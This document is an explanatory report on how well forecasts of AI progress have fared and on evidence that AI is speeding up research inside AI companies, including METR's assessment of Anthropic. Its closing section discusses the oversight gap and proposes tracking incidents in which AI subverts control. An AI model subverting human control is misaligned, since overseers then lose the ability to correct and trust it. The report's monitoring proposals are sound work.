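Planners who distrust trend lines often ask people instead. A forecaster can consider things that no fitted curve includes, such as a rumoured training method or a likely change in the law, and can answer questions for which nobody has collected data. But human forecasts are also indicators with their own errors, and enough of them can now be checked against outcomes to measure some of those errors.

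### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster's number of correct answers is not very informative because it depends on how hard the questions were, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out. Statisticians look at calibration and resolution instead. Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. They have *resolution* if the events they call likely happen more often than the ones they call unlikely.

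Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Ann gives every event 50%. Ben gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Carl sorts the events exactly as Ben does but gives them 95% and 5%. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. It has three parts:

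Brier score = r(1 − r) − resolution + calibration error

Here r is the share of all events that happened, in this case a half. Resolution is the average squared gap between r and the share of events in each group that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's share and the probability the forecaster gave.

| Forecaster | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
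|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Carl | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.15² = 0.0225 | 0.1825 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish one event from another. Carl knows as much as Ben but scores worse because he is overconfident. Planners who know Carl's record can move his probabilities towards 50%, but no such adjustment would make Ann's forecasts useful.

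### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The group was unusually bullish, as half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

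Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and 111 to 149 did so on each question. The starting levels in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model where it had set the record.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
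| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

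The median forecasts of benchmark scores were good. On four of the five benchmarks, the median was far closer to the actual score than a forecast of no change. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, it was only slightly closer, with an error of 7 points instead of 9. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast for the same benchmark was too high.

The respondents' combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this overstates their accuracy because two errors cancelled. OpenAI announced o3 halfway through the survey, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

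Revenue was the largest miss in dollars, partly because the survey's starting figure was an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion from the correct starting figure. It actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, and a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than their median.

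The risk questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, and dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Three related questions about one company are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and the outcomes depended on how OpenAI classified its models as well as on what the models could do. On the weapons question, many respondents doubted that models could invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but they also doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help, which it thinks was wrong.

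Across the five benchmarks combined, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly as intended. For revenue and public concern, the share was 65%. However, all the respondents forecast the same few outcomes, so a surprise on one question could make a hundred intervals miss together. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue. The group's forecasts for SWE-bench and revenue erred in the same directions.

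### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The AI Digest sample consisted mainly of enthusiasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited a broader one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. The institute also recruited about 60 *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and 1,400 members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts.

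In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

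The miss is real but less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the post noted that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two. The previous leaders had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's score has a typical sampling error of 12 percentage points, and when many models take such a short test, the top scorer will often be one that got lucky.

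In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey began. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

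Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling about every seven months, METR's trend since 2019. A doubling every four months would give more than 6 hours. The median expert therefore forecast as if progress would return to its older, slower pace. METR's estimates for the strongest models are very imprecise, so one reading in May cannot prove that forecast wrong, but it was already close to 3.4 hours with over seven months to go.

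Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

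### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this pace roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. The scenario is a hypothesis precise enough to check, but some of its authors expected slower progress, including Lifland, whose median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

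In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means that reality kept pace and 50% means that it moved half as fast. Averaging these estimates within categories such as compute and revenue, then averaging the categories, gives roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which it considers a weaker sign of progress than capability.

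The individual grades vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The grade for time horizons depends on whether the prediction is taken from the authors' forecasting model or from the graph they had published, which contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph. A strict grader would use the published graph.

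Some of the shortfall arose because AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. The group later explained that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to its original estimate for the start of the year. Progress on this measure was behind the scenario, but the multiplier makes it look slower than it was.

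AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. This time the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, along with older compute predictions, and graded public and internal research speed-ups separately. Because of these changes, the increase from 65% to 75% is not evidence that progress accelerated between the two gradings.

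A planner could use the multiplier to stretch the scenario's calendar. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen and a half months. But the delay differs from one measure to the next, so a single ratio cannot capture it, and the authors expect slower growth in compute and staff to lengthen the later stages further. They also doubt that anyone will be able to tell with confidence by the end of 2026 whether the scenario's takeoff will begin in 2027.

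### Metaculus dates for weakly general AI

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can predict when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. When 1,523 people had forecast on the site's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median date was October 2027. By the end of December 2024, when 1,581 people had forecast, the median had moved a year earlier, to 14 October 2026. It then moved later again, to 2 May 2027 by 18 July 2025, and was 19 April 2027 on 31 August, six months later than the December median.

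As a group, the forecasters probably became slightly more optimistic about the pace of progress during 2025, even though their median arrival date moved later. In December 2024 they gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 1 September 2025. Ruling out that quarter of the distribution, because the system had not arrived, would by itself have moved the median to late 2027 or early 2028. The actual median at the end of August was several months earlier than that. This calculation assumes that all the forecasters keep their forecasts current, which some surely don't.

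The criteria are another complication. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires one unified system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, score well on a language test and the maths section of the SAT, and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In a betting market on the same question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one participant bet "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Developers have little commercial reason to train a flagship model on an old Atari game, so the date could keep getting later while models improve at everything else.

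### Why the records disagree

AI progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted and faster than the institute's panel expected. The two forecasts for the end of 2026 differed by a factor of 35. A central trajectory at AI 2027's pace reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then, while the panel's median was 3.4 hours.

The forecasts also covered different things. The same AI Digest respondents forecast benchmarks well and revenue badly, so no single number describes their optimism. The date of a survey also matters. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that opinion was gloomy in October 2025 and reversed within about two months, after Claude Opus 4.5 persuaded many programmers that AI agents worked. The Metaculus readings predate that reversal. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the institute's panel raised its estimate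 of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts.

A planner should be wary of any claim that AI is ahead of or behind expectations unless it specifies whose expectations, for which quantity, and on what date.

### From one-year questions to general AI

Experts on the institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, and superforecasters gave 2047. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without this assumption, the chance of general AI by 2050 falls from 50% to about 40%, and the median date moves to the late 2050s.

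Panel results can be misread in other ways. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the institute had presented a predicted share of panel votes as the probability of a scenario, and the institute changed its wording. If panelists expect 55% of their colleagues to pick a scenario, that does not mean the scenario has a 55% chance of happening.

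Nobody can score forecasts for 2050 yet, and the evidence so far suggests that accuracy on one-year questions is little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. The institute scored 38 questions from its 2022 tournament and found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on the risk of human extinction. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later.

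One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose causal forecast the previous section described, differ over how closely benchmarks track general ability, and another year of results is unlikely to settle that. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds about the risk of an AI catastrophe. One group put that risk at 20% by 2100 and the other at 0.12%, and neither group moved far towards the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to move far towards each other after four months of discussion.

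Short-run records still have some value despite these results. The 2022 comparison included questions on climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and compared forecasters' records on them with their beliefs about risk, which depend on much besides the speed of progress. Someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance had probably underestimated how fast AI was improving, and it would be reasonable to trust that person's dates for general AI less. A good score on a dozen correlated questions is much weaker evidence, because it may reflect one correct guess about reasoning models.

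### Use in planning and release decisions

Group medians are more useful to planners than individual forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. But individuals beat neither a no-change forecast nor a simple trend, and the medians did not beat the trend either. Those results cover all 38 questions, many about slow-moving quantities, so a no-change forecast would have done worse on the AI questions alone. They still suggest that a planner with a good data series should start from its trend and ask people mainly whether the trend will continue.

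Human forecasts are more useful where a series is short or missing, though the revenue miss shows that they can be badly wrong there. Forecasters can also predict what an early signal would lead to. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the institute, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, if certain hypothetical results on AI research came true. A ministry could use such forecasts to prepare its response in advance. With so few participants, the disagreements are more informative than the medians.

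Forecasting questions that will have clear answers are hard to write. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who concluded that AI had already got a paper into a top mathematics journal, contrary to a prediction from January, but found the case ambiguous after checking. A planner who intends to act on a forecast should decide beforehand who will judge the outcome and from what evidence.

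A panel's median forecast is seldom enough to decide whether to release a model. Most panel questions are about the frontier, not the model awaiting release. Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The panel's 2026 survey took three weeks, and in that time a single new model doubled the current value of the metric being forecast. A median also leaves out the unlikely but serious outcomes that matter most for safety. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent thought OpenAI would probably not raise its weapons-risk level in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and this was the forecasters' largest error. A developer who had done less testing because of that forecast would have been least prepared for weapons risk.

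## Evidence from real work and inside AI companies

Anyone forecasting AI progress has to guess how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and the AI Futures Project overestimated this for early 2025. AI companies are better placed to know because they have records of their own experiments, test scores for models they have not released, and staff who use those models every day. The public sees only part of this evidence, usually months later.

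### The order in which the measures move

A gain in AI ability appears first inside the company that achieves it. Researchers finish experiments faster, or hand more of them to AI. Training then produces a stronger model, which the company tests and gives to its staff. Public benchmark scores change only when outsiders get access. Adoption and revenue rise after that, because customers need time to change how they work.

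| Measure | When it moves | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Research activity | while the company is still developing the next model | the company |
| Scores of unreleased models | when training ends | the company, sometimes invited reviewers |
| Public benchmark scores | at release | everyone |
| Adoption | over the months or years after release | partly public |
| Revenue | as customers start to pay | partly public |

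The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and Models 3 and 4 by October. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Models 2, 3 and 4 were still unreleased in early November, so anyone who relied on public benchmarks was at least three months behind Anthropic's staff. At the public frontier's pace of about 15 ECI points a year, three months of progress is nearly 4 points, or twice the typical error in one model's score.

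Company disclosures also lag behind events. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi thinks that delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is a poor early sign of capability because customers don't pay much for a model until it has reached them and proved useful. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that fierce competition can also push prices below what the models are worth to users. He calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

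Most of the apparent acceleration in these figures could come from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. A planner should therefore look at each company separately before concluding that demand is accelerating.

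Revenue is a leading indicator of investment. It pays for computing power and helps persuade investors to fund more of it, and a very large data centre takes two to three years to build. Revenue growth in 2026 can therefore help forecast computing capacity in 2028, even if it is weak evidence of which abilities appeared in 2026.

Adoption can keep rising long after a capability has appeared, as more firms learn to use existing models. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Both numbers help planners estimate how work is changing or how much computing power users will need, but adoption would probably have risen for some time even if models had stopped improving.

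### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. It published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

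*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes test scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to.

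The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times in Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released. The internal models that followed Claude Mythos Preview make it harder to believe that it was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, a claim that thezvi argues one could still make from the public models alone. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could also date models that were never released.

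The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa reports that it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters most when scores are near the maximum. Under the S-shaped curve behind the public ECI, a rise from 88% to 98% counts for about 95% as much as an earlier rise from 50% to 88%. If task difficulties follow a bell curve instead, the figure is about 75%. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a growing share of its recent progress falls in the range where the curves differ.

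METR's estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the estimate from Anthropic's models alone could be better.

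Naam adds in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while without speeding up the frontier. On Epoch AI's fit, the public frontier was still rising at about 14 points a year up to September 2026. A doubling in one company's rate therefore isn't enough reason for a planner to double the growth rate assumed for the whole field.

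Most of the METR team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

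### How METR separated AI from other causes

A company can speed up its progress by using more computing power, so METR first checked Anthropic's compute records. Training compute was still growing, but METR is confident that its growth had not sped up, so it would not explain faster progress.

METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument that these may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. A single breakthrough raises scores once, and they should then return to their earlier rate of improvement. If scores keep rising at the faster rate, the cause must persist or grow. Help from AI fits because Anthropic's staff used stronger models as the year went on.

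The interviews only partly supported this explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it calls that figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, the 80% figure means AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

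METR argues by elimination, so if it underestimated any other cause, AI's share would be lower. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis makes the 80% estimate look less secure, but it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, because a company can spend more on staff, data and small experiments without its training compute growing any faster.

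### How far outsiders can check the assessment

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also redacted. Outsiders can compare the AECI with public scores for models that Anthropic has released, but they cannot test whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

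Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up progress could defeat the purpose of monitoring it. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks is ideal.

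Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. These disclosures suggest that METR is honest, but they also show how much such an assessment depends on the company's cooperation.

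METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work significantly, but by less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible, Brinsa reports. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The AECI estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, so nobody could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

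### Trials and self-reports of productivity

Many of the other figures concern *uplift*, the change in people's output or speed caused by access to AI. The best way to measure it is a randomised trial. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could do with AI. They took 19% longer with AI, according to the result quoted in *AI makes them slower* (cocoaphony, 2025), yet they believed it had made them faster. The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it applies to the tools of early 2025. The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant because companies continue to rely on what their staff report.

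METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that many developers had become so reliant on AI that they would not work without it. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) quotes a participant who avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, for fear of having to do them without AI.

This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has five tasks that each take 4 hours without AI and 3 with it, and a sixth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Across all six, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 17, a speed-up of 2.4 times. If the programmer withholds the sixth task, the trial only records a cut from 20 hours to 15, a speed-up of 1.3 times. METR believes that AI's effect on coding productivity has improved but says it can no longer measure it reliably with this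 design.

Cheaper methods give much less certain answers. In another February 2026 study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff. METR used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared the estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times the actual times. The method covers only tasks for which people chose to use AI, including some they would not have attempted without it, so it provides little evidence about the rest of their work.

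Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in its earlier baseline years. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware notes that the post's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

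Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much writing eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output. Assuming each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every economic model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2 times from coding agents alone. In one simple model of this type, coding and all other work matter equally and neither can fully replace the other, which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8 times. If coding matters only half as much as everything else, the uplift is 2 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that code quality has not changed.

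The highest estimates come from staff opinions. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and for the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

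Outside estimates from earlier in the year are far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times some months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. People who report being four or twelve times as productive may be counting only the tasks they do with AI.

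### Why individual uplift differs from faster progress

Even accurate reports of individual uplift would not show how fast a company's models were improving. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, the researcher finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Improvements on narrow tasks can be even larger. One of Anthropic's recurring tests asks a model to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, but nobody claims that Anthropic's overall progress sped up nearly as much.

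Cotra works in the other direction and asks how much faster researchers would have to be for a company's progress to double. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to provide all of the extra progress. Suppose compute and methods each contributed 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. Doubling the total to 4 with compute still at 1 requires 3 units from methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If compute had contributed half as much as methods, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

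Better methods in turn need both researchers and experiments, and experiments use computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and writes research output, in effect, as

output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra widens the required improvement in methods to a range of 2–3 times, to allow for uncertainty, and gets a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour. Her rough estimate for today is 10 times, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12 times reported by Anthropic's staff.

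That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the required uplift changes so much with the overall acceleration. The table applies Cotra's steps to METR's central estimate, both ends of METR's range, and the figure for all developers. It assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

| Overall progress compared with before | Required speed-up in methods | Required labour uplift |
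|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| 3 times | 4–5 | 16–25 |

Any uplift from 2 to 25 times is therefore consistent with METR's range, so the true uplift could be several times lower than the staff estimate and still fit. The equal weights in the formula are also an assumption. If experiments matter more than labour, researchers need a larger uplift to produce the same acceleration.

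### AI-led research and real-task horizons

METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting people, with only early signs of AI doing important work alone. Anthropic measures more autonomous work with its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The index, described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

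The rise is striking but hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot see the projects or check who led them. People tend to hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining 74% may take longer to automate. The share also does not translate directly into speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work without taking up any staff time and nothing else changed, the same people would finish about 1.35 times as much.

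The two readings are also too few to extrapolate with confidence. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve that starts at 0.9% and passes through 26% reaches it in October 2026, or earlier if the starting value is lower. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. This is a possible scenario for planners to consider, but the data cover less than a year of work at one company.

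OpenAI's data show more modest results. In September 2026 it published monthly success rates for AI on internal tasks of different lengths, covering January to July, and it extended the series in November. Google published a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure above the published one to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faults in the AI's tools.

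These horizons are far shorter than those estimated from benchmark scores. Naam converts capability scores into METR-style 80% time horizons, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles for about every five-point increase in ECI. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as the real-task horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress.

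Naam acknowledges that part of the gap comes from METR's human timings, since an expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth of the recorded time. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of 3 to 4 times, or six to eight months. The rest probably comes from the unclear goals and missing background knowledge in real work.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. This counts against using METR's trend to predict when research will be automated. But the set of tasks was not fixed. Researchers who get a better model are likely to give it harder or vaguer work, which can hold down the success rate while the model improves. OpenAI would need to rerun a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model to separate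 changes in the model from changes in the tasks.

OpenAI's short horizons are compatible with METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Researchers can speed up considerably by delegating hundreds of short tasks, checking the results and correcting the failures, even if AI rarely finishes a long project alone.

### Proposed measures of research automation

These figures all use different definitions, and most come from companies that chose what to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a broader set of metrics and argues that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out much of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. There is also little data on the consequences of automation, such as whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research.

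Their other main concern is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by giving people more time and better monitoring tools. It could also widen the gap by producing more code and decisions than people can review, or by leaving researchers without the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. The table lists measures they recommend companies track.

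| Question | Easier measures | Measures that take more effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI help safety research as much as capability research? | tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys | randomised trials that compare people and AI |
| Is human oversight keeping up? | use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do | incidents in which AI subverts control; later reviews of how well oversight worked |
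| How much research has AI taken over? | number of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; capital's share of research spending | how researchers spend their time |

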